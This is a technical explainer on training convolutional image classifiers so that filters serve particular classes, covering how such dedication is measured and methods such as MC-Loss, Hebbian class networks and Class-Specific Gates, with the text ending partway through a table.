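# Training convolutional networks to route classes through dedicated filters

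## What does it mean for a filter to serve a class, and how is it measured?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mostly for images. To classify a photograph, it computes a score for every class on a fixed list (plane, cat, truck and so on) and predicts the class with the highest score. It computes these scores using hundreds or thousands of small pattern detectors called filters. Standard training adjusts the filters until the network makes few classification errors, but it does not tie particular filters to particular classes. As a result, the network usually recognises a cat with many filters, most of which also respond to dogs, deer or trucks.

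Some researchers change the training or the architecture so that each filter serves one class or a few. An image of a cat then takes a recognisable route through the network. A route is the set of filters, layer by layer, that an image or a class uses on its way to the prediction. The researchers hope this will make networks easier to understand and to split into reusable parts, and perhaps make abnormal inputs detectable by their unusual routes. Whether any of this works depends on what "serve" means, and researchers have several measures of it that do not always agree.

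### From pixels to a class score

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, often three pixels wide and three high. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds the products. It writes the sum into an output grid, shifts the filter and repeats. The finished grid is the filter's channel, or feature map, and its values are high wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. Most networks then replace every negative value with zero. A filter whose channel is zero everywhere is inactive for that image.

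Each layer applies many filters to the same input, and the resulting channels become the next layer's input, so later filters respond to combinations of earlier patterns. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer, each 11 pixels square, and 256 in its fifth and last convolutional layer (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*). Pooling layers in between shrink the channels by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

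AlexNet ends in three further layers of densely connected units. Many later networks end more simply: they average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions, which leaves one number per filter, and pass those numbers to a linear classifier. If $a_k$ is the average for filter $k$, the score for class $c$ is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\, a_k$$

where the weights $w_{ck}$ and the offset $b_c$ come from training. A last function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Take ResNet-20, a small network that researchers often train on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Its last convolutional layer has 64 filters, so the whole image comes down to 64 numbers. Suppose filter 7 averages 0.8 on some image, with a weight of 2.0 for "plane" and 1.5 for "ship". It adds 1.6 to one score and 1.2 to the other. In that network filter 7 serves both classes,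 and seeing it active does not tell anyone which of the two the network will predict.

### Late filters and entanglement

Early filters have little to do with particular classes because they detect colours and edges, which help in recognising every class. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Qin and Chen, 2018) computed each filter's average response to each CIFAR-10 class in VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers. A filter's ten averages were close together in early layers and further apart in late layers. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found the same trend on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Several methods therefore try to dedicate only the filters of the last convolutional layer to classes.

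Each filter usually serves many classes and each class uses many filters, which Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) call filter-class entanglement in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *PICNN* that a layer with $N$ filters has $2^N$ possible subsets, any of which might encode a class. A 64-filter layer in ResNet-20 has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ subsets, far too many to search for the one that encodes "cat".

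Entanglement is not obviously a defect. Cats and dogs both have fur, so it is efficient for them to share a fur filter. Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, a rescaling step used in most modern networks, makes individual filters less class-selective, and that networks with it are more robust to losing filters. Dedicating filters to classes therefore works against a tendency of ordinary training that apparently benefits the network.

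### Finding routes after training

One can look for routes without touching the training at all. In 2018 Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, took a trained network, froze its weights and attached a control gate to every channel. A gate is a number that multiplies the channel: zero blocks it, one passes it unchanged. (Wang and colleagues let their gates rise above one, up to ten, to make up for the channels they close.) For a single image $x$ they then train only the gates $\Lambda$, minimising

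$$L\big(f(x),\, f(x;\Lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

The first term grows as the gated network's output departs from the original output. The second penalizes every open gate, so gates close unless they are needed to preserve the output. All gates start at one. The procedure runs for 30 steps and keeps the lowest-loss setting that leaves the predicted class unchanged. It doesn't use the true label, so if the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the gates show the route to "dog".

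On VGG-16 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, this left about 13.5% of the channels open on average. Two simpler procedures, which removed the channels with the smallest weights or the weakest activity until the prediction changed, kept almost 89%. Wang and colleagues then took the full network and switched off only the 1% of each route's channels with the largest gates. This removed about five of some 4,000 channels, but top-1 accuracy (the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct) fell by 33.84 percentage points. The gate settings also grouped increasingly well by class in later layers.

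*DRNet* (2019) turns these per-image routes into class routes by averaging the gates of 100 images per class. To tell two classes apart, the method runs only the channels that matter to at least one of them. VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 used 33% of its channels to distinguish planes from trucks, and accuracy fell from 99.00% to 98.85%. It used 40% of its channels to distinguish cats from dogs.

A small set of channels can reproduce the network's output without being the channels the network used. If a filter receives +2 from filter A and −3 from filter B, the sum is −1 and the filter outputs zero. If the search closes B's gate, the same filter outputs 2 and joins the route only because B was removed. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, built a search that deliberately exploits this effect, and about 69% of the units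 in its routes had been inactive in the original network. The figure was about 8% for Wang and colleagues' gates when they started at one, but random starting values produced routes that differed more from what the network had used. Khakzar and colleagues define inactive units as irrelevant, which is disputable because the absence of a pattern can also be informative. Still, their result casts little doubt on Wang and colleagues' routes, though it shows that the routes depend on a starting value that the original work set without comment.

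The larger limitation is that gates fitted after training describe the network without changing it, so a filter that served six classes still serves six. Liang and colleagues give this as their reason for intervening during training. The same argument appears in the wider literature on explaining neural networks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how doubts about the faithfulness of after-the-fact explanations have led researchers towards networks with the explanation built in.

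### The class selectivity index

The most common score for a single filter comes from neuroscience, and Morcos and colleagues adapted it to deep networks. Average the filter's channel to one number per image, then average those numbers over all images of each class. Call the highest class average $\mu_{max}$ and the mean over all other classes $\mu_{-max}$. The class selectivity index is

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

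A filter whose average response is 0.9 on planes and 0.3 on everything else scores (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. A score of zero means the filter has the same average response to every class, and a score of one means it responds only to its favourite class.

Morcos and colleagues and *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) both point out that the index undervalues filters that carry information about several classes. For example, if a filter outputs 1 for five of ten classes and 0 for the other five, its output always rules out half the classes. Yet its index is only 0.38, because its highest class mean is 1 and the mean over the other nine classes is 4/9.

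High scores can mislead too, because the index compares only average responses. Gale and colleagues examined a unit in one of AlexNet's dense layers with an index of 0.92 for monarch butterflies, which means that its average response to monarchs was 24 times its average response to everything else. But 5.8% of the monarch images did not activate the unit at all, and at the threshold that best separated monarchs from the rest, over 99% of the images above it showed something else. That percentage is so high partly because monarchs made up only 1,241 of the 721,536 images. A unit that fires for even a tenth of the others fires for about 72,000 images without monarchs.

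A high selectivity index does not show that the network relies on the filter. Morcos and colleagues switched off filters one at a time and compared the damage with each filter's selectivity. In their CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was negative (−0.428), so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from early layers, and they found no relationship in late layers. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports a similar result for a fully trained ResNet-50, where removing the most selective channels hurt accuracy less than removing random ones. All these networks had standard training. A network trained to dedicate filters to classes might well depend on them more, but a selectivity score cannot establish that.

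### The mutual information score

Liang and colleagues wanted one number for the entanglement of a whole layer. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For every filter $k$ and class $c$ they estimate the mutual information between the filter's averaged activation and the yes-or-no question of whether the image belongs to $c$. They keep each filter's best class and average over the filters:

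$$MIS = \operatorname{mean}_k\, \max_c\, MI(a_k;\, \mathbf{1}_{y=c})$$

Suppose a layer has two filters and there are ten equally common classes. The first filter is on for planes and off for everything else, so its state fully determines whether an image shows a plane, and it scores 0.325 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The second is the half-and-half filter from above, which gives only partial information about whether the image shows a plane and scores 0.075 nats. The layer's score is the average of the two, 0.20 nats.

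The half-and-half filter also does badly here, because the score is computed for one class at a time. The score also ignores whether a filter turns on or off for the class. A filter that is on for every class except planes separates planes from the rest, so it also earns the full 0.325, although its selectivity index is 0.06 and few people would call it a plane filter.

The ceiling also falls as the number of classes grows. Knowing whether an image belongs to a particular class provides at most 0.325 nats of information when there are ten equally common classes, 0.056 when there are 100, and 0.031 when there are 200. This largely explains why the ResNet-18 that Guo and colleagues trained to have dedicated filters scores 0.243 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.026 on a 100-class dataset and 0.017 on a 200-class one. These scores are roughly 75%, 46% and 54% of their ceilings, a much smaller decline than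 in the raw scores. Liang and colleagues report a score of 0.63 for ImageNet, which is impossible under their own definition because the ceiling for 1,000 equally common classes is about 0.008. The reported score must come from a different calculation or a large estimation error. It is best not to compare this score across datasets.

### Overlap between routes

Selectivity and mutual information describe filters. To compare two routes, one can treat each as a set of filters and measure their overlap. The standard measure is the Jaccard index, the number of filters the sets share divided by the number of distinct filters across both. For example, the sets {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6} share two of six distinct filters, which gives an index of 0.33.

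*Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) builds two measures on this index, cohesion and coupling, whose names come from software engineering. Cohesion is the average Jaccard index over all pairs of images of one class. If three plane images use filters {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, the pairs score 1, 0.33 and 0.33, and the cohesion is 0.56. Coupling is the Jaccard index between the modules of two classes, where a class's module is the part of the network left after removing the filters that class does not use. Good separation requires both high cohesion and low coupling, because a network that sent every image through the same filters would have perfect cohesion without separating the classes.

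Coupling depends on how many of a class's images must use a filter for it to join the class's module. Qi and colleagues define the module to include any filter that at least one image of the class uses, so the plane module above is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Its coupling with a ship module of {3, 4, 7, 8} is 2/8, or 0.25. But when they split a trained network into modules, they keep a filter only if more than a set share of the class's images use it. If that share is one half, filters 5 and 6 drop out of the plane module, and the coupling in the same network rises to 2/6, or 0.33.

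Module size also affects the Jaccard index. Two modules that each keep a random half of the filters have an index of about 0.33 by chance, and two that each keep a random tenth have about 0.05. Low coupling between small modules is therefore weak evidence that training has separated the classes. The sets also don't record how open each gate is, so a gate barely above zero counts as much as one that is fully open.

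### Removing filters and keeping them

Unlike these scores, the removal test measures how filters affect the network's behaviour. Researchers delete the filters assigned to a class, normally by setting their channels to zero, and check whether the network can still recognise that class. When Liang and colleagues deleted the filters that their training method had assigned to "plane", the network stopped recognising planes. A standard network with its "plane" filters deleted still recognised them. The comparison is not quite fair, because they chose the filters differently. In the first network they deleted filters with a learned gate above 0.5, and in the standard network they deleted the 10% of filters with the strongest average response to planes.

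Removing a filter may leave a class unharmed only because other filters carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos stress that this redundancy makes the removal of any one filter look harmless even when the information it carries is essential. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that experiments removing many filters together suggested a mild benefit from selectivity, while single removals had suggested none. Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by training networks with a direct penalty or reward for selectivity. The method of removal also matters, since Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a channel at its average value did more damage than fixing it at zero. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure because it can hide damage to individual classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues in which deleting selective units hurt particular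 classes while others improved, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

The keep-only test deletes every filter except those of the chosen classes and measures whether the remaining filters are enough to recognize those classes. Yu and colleagues kept 10% of the filters in the last six convolutional layers of VGG-16, chosen separately for each CIFAR-10 class, and used each cut-down network to decide whether an image belonged to its class. On average, a network accepted 98.6% of the images in its class and 11.0% of the images outside it. Because the ten classes are equally large, there are nine times as many images outside a class as in it, so about half of the images a network accepts don't belong to its class. We can learn very little from a keep-only result without a false-positive rate, because a network left with only plane filters has little evidence for anything but planes.

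A related problem arises when the true label determines which filters stay open, because the pattern of open filters then reveals the label. Guo and colleagues saw this during training, when the error of their gated path dropped to zero almost immediately, so they switched to selecting filters by the network's predicted class.

Redundancy makes the keep-only test too easy to pass, just as it makes the removal test too hard. Guo and colleagues ran both tests on standard networks with randomly assigned groups of filters. On six animal classes, DenseNet-121 scored 91.7% with a random group and 91.8% with all its filters, so the random group was sufficient even though it was not dedicated. Both tests are needed to show that filters are dedicated to a class, because the network must recognise the class from those filters alone and fail to recognise it without them.

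The behavioural tests and the information score can also conflict. Guo and colleagues compared a standard VGG-11 with one trained for dedicated filters on STL-10, another ten-class image set. After the class's group of filters was removed, accuracy was 69.7% in the standard network and 31.6% in the other, which indicates much greater dedication in the second. Yet its mutual information score was slightly lower, at 0.131 compared with 0.142, which indicates slightly less dedication. The removal figures deserve more weight because they measure what the network can no longer do, but some of the gap must come from the standard network's groups being random.

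## What happens when each filter is given its class before training?

The simplest way to dedicate filters is to assign each one to a single class in a fixed table before training. With 60 filters and ten classes, filters 1 to 6 might be assigned to planes and 7 to 12 to cars. The researcher then adds a term to the training loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) that rewards each filter for responding to its own class. Training adjusts the weights but not the table. If the network starts from random weights, it doesn't matter which six filters are assigned to planes, because no filter detects anything useful yet.

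### Label-consistent neurons

An early version comes from Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Discriminative Features via Label Consistent Neural Network*. They usually assigned classes to the units of a late, densely connected layer, so they speak of neurons instead of filters. Suppose the layer has seven neurons and there are three classes. Each class gets two neurons, and the spare one goes to the class whose images vary most in appearance, say the second. The target output for any image of that class is then $q = (0,0,1,1,1,0,0)$. If $x$ is the layer's actual output, the loss is

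$$L = L_c + \alpha\,\lVert q - A x\rVert^2$$

where $L_c$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term, and $A$ is a square matrix that the network learns along with everything else.

The matrix $A$ makes the constraint much weaker. The loss compares the target with $Ax$, so the neurons in $x$ can stay entangled as long as some linear mixture of them reproduces the target. This seems to be roughly what happened on UCF101, a set of 13,320 video clips of 101 human actions. The layer had 4,096 neurons, about 40 per class. Its response was still spread widely before the matrix was applied, and peaked sharply at the right class afterwards. For two example classes, Jiang and colleagues report the entropy of the response before the matrix, which measures how evenly it is spread over the neurons, as 10.2 to 11.4 bits in the standard networks and 9.4 to 11.0 bits in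 theirs. A perfectly even spread would give 12 bits, and a response confined to 40 neurons could give at most 5.3.

The extra term raised accuracy on the video frames from 77.5% to 80.7% and cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 10.41% to 9.75%. The largest gain, from 62.6% to 68.7% on ImageNet, was over a weak baseline, which had the right class among its top five guesses for 85.5% of images. The published version of the same network reached 89.9% on that measure, and the network trained with the extra term reached 89.0%. Jiang and colleagues point out that the term brings label information directly to a hidden layer, which makes deep networks easier to train. That could improve accuracy whether or not the neurons become class-specific.

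### A bank of filters for each class

Two of the same researchers later removed the matrix. In *Learning a Discriminative Filter Bank within a CNN for Fine-grained Recognition*, Wang, Morariu and Davis (2016) wanted to distinguish classes that differ only in small details, such as 200 kinds of bird or 196 models of car. They added a layer with ten filters per class, each one position wide and high. Each filter takes as input all the channels at one position of the previous layer, so it acts as a detector for a small patch of the image.

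The method takes each filter's highest response in the image, averages the ten values for each class and applies a classification loss to the averages. No learned weights lie between the filters and this loss, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the filters or the layers below them.

This part of the network failed to converge from a random start. One risk is that every class average drifts to the same constant. Wang, Morariu and Davis therefore initialized each class's filters from patches of that class's training images that strongly activated a pretrained network. On the birds, accuracy was 82.2% with neither this initialization nor the class loss, 84.4% with the initialization alone and 85.8% with both, so assigning filters to classes added 1.4 points.

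On average, the filters responded most to test images of their own class. One Tesla Model S filter picked out the car's tail. The filters also showed weaker peaks in response to other classes, which Wang, Morariu and Davis attribute to similar cars, such as the Audi A4 and A6, and to common patterns, such as licence plates. The network also has a second stream of ordinary, unassigned filters. That stream scored 80.3% alone and the filter-bank stream 82.0%, so the full network's 85.8% depends on both.

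### MC-Loss

*The Devil is in the Channels* (Chang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) introduces the mutual-channel loss, or MC-Loss, which acts on the last convolutional layer of an existing network and needs no extra layers. Each of the $c$ classes has its own group of $\xi$ channels. The loss trains every channel in a group to be useful for recognising its class, and the channels within a group to respond to different parts of the image.

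The first part is a classification term. At each training step, the method switches off a random half of the channels in every group, rounded down, so one channel in three. At every position it keeps only the largest value among the group's remaining channels. It averages these values over the image to get one score per class:

$$g(F_i) = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{k=1}^{WH}\max_{j}\; m_{ij}\,F_{ijk}$$

Here $F_{ijk}$ is the value of channel $j$ of class $i$ at position $k$, the channel is $W$ by $H$ positions in size, and the mask $m_{ij}$ is 0 for a channel that is switched off and 1 otherwise. If $y$ is the true class, the classification term is

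$$L_{dis} = -\log\frac{e^{g(F_y)}}{\sum_i e^{g(F_i)}}$$

The diversity term leaves the mask out. It applies a softmax to each channel, which turns its values into shares that sum to one over the positions. It then takes the largest share at each position, adds these up and averages over the classes:

$$L_{div} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\max_{j}\frac{e^{F_{ijk}}}{\sum_{k'}e^{F_{ijk'}}}$$

A group scores 1 if its channels are identical and almost $\xi$ if each has a sharp peak in a different place. The full loss is $L_{CE} + \mu\,(L_{dis} - \lambda L_{div})$, where $L_{CE}$ is the network's ordinary classification loss. The minus sign means that greater diversity lowers the loss.

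Suppose there are two classes, plane and ship, with three channels each, and the channels have only four positions. A photograph of a plane might give these values:

| Channel | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plane 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Plane 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ship 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

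If the mask switches off plane 1 and ship 3, the largest remaining plane values are 0, 3, 2 and 0, which average 1.25. The ship values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. The softmax gives "plane" a probability of 0.73, and $L_{dis}$ is 0.31. If planes 2 and 3 had been blank, the plane score would be zero, the probability would fall to 0.44 and the loss would rise to 0.83. A group that relies on one good channel therefore has a higher loss whenever the mask hides that channel, which pushes the other two to learn something about planes.

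For the diversity term, plane 1 has a share of 0.95 at position 1, plane 2 has 0.87 at position 2 and plane 3 has 0.71 at position 3. The largest share at position 4 is 0.10. The plane group's score is the sum of these shares, 2.63 out of a possible 3. The ship group scores 1.30, partly because two of its channels coincide and partly because weak channels have nearly even shares. $L_{div}$ is the average of the two scores, 1.96.

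On an image of a plane, the two terms pull the ship channels in opposite directions. If ship 3 rose from 1 to 3, the ship group's diversity would increase from 1.30 to 1.70, but with no mask its class score would also rise, from 0.5 to 1.0. Chang and colleagues tried applying the diversity term only to the image's true class, which would remove this conflict, but accuracy fell by up to 0.8 points on their four datasets, so they kept the version that rewards some activity in the wrong groups.

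Their heat maps of bird photographs suggest that both parts work as intended. With the full loss, a class's three channels highlighted different regions, such as the head, wings and feet. Without the diversity term, the three looked alike, and without the masking, only one highlighted an informative region. However, these are a few selected images, and they don't show how strongly the same channels respond to other species.

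At prediction time, the network runs without the MC-Loss branch. Its fully connected classifier takes every channel as input, with no mask or groups, so it can use ship 3 as evidence for "plane". MC-Loss therefore shapes what the channels detect but does not control how the network uses them. Only a removal test could show whether recognising planes depends on the plane channels.

### A class for every filter in every layer

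The methods so far fix the classes of filters in one or a few late layers. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (Loverich, 2026) fixes them in every learned layer and also changes how the network learns. Standard training uses backpropagation, which measures the error at the output and traces it back through the layers to find how each weight should change. Loverich's networks use no backpropagation and calculate no gradients. Each weight changes according to the activity of the two units it connects, which is called Hebbian learning, and the class assignment determines the direction of the change.

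The network for CIFAR-10 has three convolutional layers, each with 1,280 filters, 128 per class. The table does not restrict the connections between layers, so a cat filter in the second layer receives the outputs of all the first-layer filters, whatever their class.

At each position, the eight filters in a class's group with the largest absolute outputs keep their values, and the other 120 drop to zero. For example, if a group had four filters with outputs 1, −4, 0.5 and 2, and kept two, the result would be 0, −4, 0 and 2. This selection happens separately for each class, so on a photograph of a plane, the cat group keeps eight filters at each position, just as the plane group does. Every image is therefore routed through filters of every class, and the classes differ only in how strongly those filters respond.

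To make a prediction, the network squares the surviving outputs, averages them within each layer and adds up the layers:

$$S_k = \sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{P_\ell K_\ell}\sum_{p,\,j}\big(h^{k}_{\ell,p,j}\big)^2$$

Here $h^{k}_{\ell,p,j}$ is the output of filter $j$ of class $k$ at position $p$ in layer $\ell$, $P_\ell$ is the number of positions and $K_\ell$ is the number of survivors per group. Suppose a network has two layers, with one position and two survivors per group in each. If the plane filters output 3 and −1 in the first layer and 2 and 2 in the second, the plane score is 10/2 + 8/2 = 9. The network predicts the class with the highest score, so unlike MC-Loss, it has no separate classifier to mix the groups again.

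Learning depends on the gap between the correct class $y$ and the highest-scoring wrong class $r$:

$$\gamma = \frac{S_y - S_r}{S_y + S_r}$$

If the prediction is correct and $\gamma$ is at least 0.05, the network learns nothing from that image. For a plane image with a plane score of 9 and a cat score of 5, $\gamma$ is 0.29, which is above the threshold. If the cat score is 8.5, $\gamma$ is only 0.03, so the network learns from the image even though its prediction was correct. It reinforces the plane filters in every layer, suppresses the cat filters and leaves the other eight classes' filters unchanged.

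For one weight, let $u$ be the incoming activity and $h$ the filter's output. The rule computes $s\,u\,h$, where $s$ is +1 for the correct class and −1 for the strongest wrong one. If the correct class is plane, and a plane filter has $u = 2$ and $h = -3$, the product is −6, so the weight decreases. This makes the output more negative, which increases its square and raises the plane score. If cat is the strongest wrong class, the same activities in a cat filter give +6 and push the output towards zero. An optimiser adapted from the Lion optimiser combines the product with a running average and uses only the sign of the result. It also shrinks the weights of very active filters to stop them growing without limit.

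This rule resembles gradient training. The product $u\,h$ is half the derivative of $h^2$ with respect to the weight, so the rule moves each weight roughly as a gradient step on the layer's own score would. It doesn't account for the effect on later layers.

Over four runs, the networks averaged 98.1% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 80.7% on CIFAR-10. A second version of the weight update gave almost identical results. Loverich also scored each layer by itself, without retraining:

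| Layers included in the score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 56.9% | 11.2% |
| Second only | 91.6% | 32.6% |
| Third only | 98.1% | 72.0% |
| All three | 98.1% | 80.7% |

On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10% accuracy, the class labels on the first layer's filters are almost useless for predicting an image's class. An edge detector assigned to "cat" will still respond to the edges of planes, as it would in a standard network.

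We can't separate the effect of the class assignment from that of the learning rule in these results, because Loverich never changed one while holding the other fixed. There is no run of the same network with backpropagation, and no run in which some filters have no class. The second would be hard to set up, because the rule uses a filter's class to determine whether to reinforce or suppress it. Loverich cites published accuracies for other methods, but notes that their architectures, preprocessing and training schedules differ. There are also no tests that remove filters, so we don't know whether the network needs a class's own filters to recognize that class.

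### The same table with a different learning signal

Some evidence on the role of the learning signal comes from related methods that Loverich cites. They descend from the Forward-Forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022. It trains each layer separately to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to deliberately wrong ones, such as an image with the wrong label. Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional Channel-wise Competitive Learning for the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, replaced the wrong examples with a class table. They divide each layer's channels equally among the classes and take the mean squared activity of each group as its class score. A softmax loss on those scores trains the layer as a classifier in its own right. (As *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) points out, this makes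 the name a misnomer, since there is no longer a second forward pass.)

The network alternates two kinds of layer. In one, every filter takes input from all the channels in the layer below. In the other, each class's filters take input only from that class's channels, so the routes are separate until the next layer mixes them again. The test error was 0.58% on MNIST, 21.89% on CIFAR-10 and 48.77% on CIFAR-100.

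*Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* (Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues, 2026) kept this kind of class table but changed the score used to train each layer. Under the original score, a uniformly bright channel does as well as one that picks out a shape. The new score adds up the squared differences between nearby positions, so a uniform channel gets zero. On the same seven-layer network, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83.7%, compared with 86.3% for backpropagation without a table. Changing the score alone added almost six points, so it is risky to credit or blame the class table for any one method's accuracy. The remaining 2.6-point gap combines the effects of using the table and training each layer separately.

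### Equal shares and no sharing

A fixed table normally gives every class the same number of filters, although some classes are harder to recognise than others. Most exceptions occur because the filters don't divide evenly among the classes. Starting from a pretrained VGG-16, Chang and colleagues had 512 channels for 200 kinds of bird, so they gave two channels to each of the first 88 classes on the list and three to each of the rest. They suspect that two channels are too few for a bird, which has many distinctive parts. Jiang and colleagues gave their spare neurons to the most varied classes, but no class could get more than one extra.

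The number of filters also has to grow with the number of classes. In *HCL-FF*, Yao, Chen and Kuo (2026) list this as a limitation of their own class-assigned network. With Loverich's 128 filters per class, a network for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 128,000 filters in every layer.

Fixed tables also make it hard for similar classes to share filters. A fur filter, for example, has to be assigned to either cats or dogs. If it is assigned to cats, it raises the cat score on every photograph of a dog, so training weakens it. The network must either learn fur twice, in forms that distinguish the two animals, or rely less on fur.

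Yao and colleagues tested a partial remedy in which early layers distinguish only broad groups of similar classes and later layers separate the individual classes. In the early layers, all the channels belonging to a group's classes count towards the group's score. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 54.7% to 61.6% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 88.8% to 88.2%. Sharing may matter more when there are many classes to confuse, but some of the gain could also come from giving the early layers an easier task.

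Another remedy is to learn the table during training. In *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel–Class Assignment*, Ghader, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed tables waste capacity because they give every class the same number of channels regardless of need and keep the groups from sharing features. Their four-layer network with a learned table reached 84.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.5% for an earlier method with a fixed table. They also changed how the network summarises and rescales its channels, so the improvement can't be attributed to the learned table alone. A version with half as many channels and some further additions still reached 81.9%.

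Chang and colleagues also tried learned assignments, which improved accuracy by up to half a point over the fixed groups. They list the ten most important channels for each of the first five bird classes. The first and second classes share seven of these channels, and the first and third share none.

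## How can a network learn which filters belong to which class?

Class-Specific Gate (CSG), Liang and colleagues' method, learns the class table together with the filters. It puts a gate between every class and every filter in the last convolutional layer, and training determines how far each gate opens. A varied class can use more filters than a uniform one, and similar classes can share filters. However, CSG uses each training image's true label to choose the gates, so the network could get the class from the gates instead of the image. Pathway to Interpretable CNNs (PICNN), a later method by Guo and colleagues, is designed to prevent this.

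### Two paths through one network

CSG stores its gates in a gate matrix $G$, with one row per class and one column per filter. Here is a small one:

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ship | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

During training, an image can take either of two paths. The standard path is the ordinary network, which passes every channel to the classifier unchanged. The gated path first multiplies each channel by its entry in the row for the image's true class. If a photograph of a ship gives channel averages of 0.5, 2, 1 and 1, the classifier on the gated path receives 0, 2, 0.2 and 0.6. For an image of true class $y$, the gated score for any class $c$ is

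$$s^G_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\, G_{yk}\, a_k$$

The gates depend on $y$, not $c$, so the same row applies to all the scores. Both paths use the same filters and classifier weights. After training, Liang and colleagues classify new images with the standard path alone, so the gates affect predictions only through their influence on the filters and weights during training.

### The loss and the cap

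Liang and colleagues started from a stricter ideal, in which every column holds a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. They relaxed it because classes often share high-level features, and because gradient descent can't search a set of matrices that contain only zeros and ones. In the version they train, a gate can take any value from 0 to 1, and the loss has three terms:

$$L = CE(y, \hat y) + \lambda_1\, CE(y, \hat y^{G}) + \lambda_2\, d(\lVert G\rVert_1,\, g)$$

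The first term is the usual classification error on the standard path, and the second is the same error on the gated path. In the third, $\lVert G\rVert_1$ is the total gate mass, the sum of all entries in the matrix. The penalty $d$ is zero when the mass is at or below a cap $g$ and grows as the mass rises above it.

The four columns of the small matrix add up to 1, 1, 1.2 and 1.6, for a mass of 4.8. Dividing by the 12 entries gives a density of 0.4. With a cap of 4.5, the excess is 0.3, so training will push some gates toward closing.

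The network could meet the cap by half-closing every filter, but this would not dedicate any filter to a class. CSG therefore requires every filter to be fully open to at least one class. The mass is then at least $K$, the number of filters, so the cap $g$ can't be lower than $K$. With $C$ classes, a network that meets both constraints has a density between $1/C$ and $g/(CK)$, which is between 0.333 and 0.375 for the small matrix.

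### One training step

A gradient step can break the rule, so CSG corrects each column afterwards. It divides the column by its largest absolute value, then clips the entries to the range from 0 to 1. If a step leaves a column at (0.8, 0.4, −0.1), division gives (1, 0.5, −0.125) and clipping gives (1, 0.5, 0).

Liang and colleagues call this an approximate projection. An exact projection would pick the closest valid column, and the difference affects which gates close. Suppose the penalty lowers every open gate by 0.1. A column of (1, 0.5, 0) becomes (0.9, 0.4, 0), which the repair changes to (1, 0.44, 0), so the weaker gate closes a little. An exact projection would give (1, 0.4, 0). But a column of (1, 1, 0) becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0), and the repair returns it to (1, 1, 0). The cap therefore can't separate two classes that share a filter equally until something in the classification error favours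 one of them.

The repair can also close gates when the penalty is inactive. If the classification error raises the top gate of (1, 0.5, 0) to 1.1, dividing all three by 1.1 lowers the second gate to about 0.45, even if the batch contained no images of the second class.

Liang and colleagues train the two paths in separate epochs, or passes through the training data. Most channels are closed on the gated path, so its gradients are much weaker than those of the standard path, and they found that training both paths at once hindered the filters from becoming class-specific. In a gated epoch, the second and third terms of the loss update the gates and the network. In a standard epoch, the first term updates only the network. On CIFAR-10, one epoch in three is gated. Accuracy fluctuates at first but settles slightly higher than with joint training.

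Liang and colleagues used a different schedule for PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs from which they cropped six kinds of animal. They had only 3,644 training images, so they started from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it for ten standard epochs, then gated two of every three epochs, with a learning rate 100 times higher on the gated path.

### How sparse the gates become

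| Dataset | Classes | Filters | Density | Expected range | Average mass per filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
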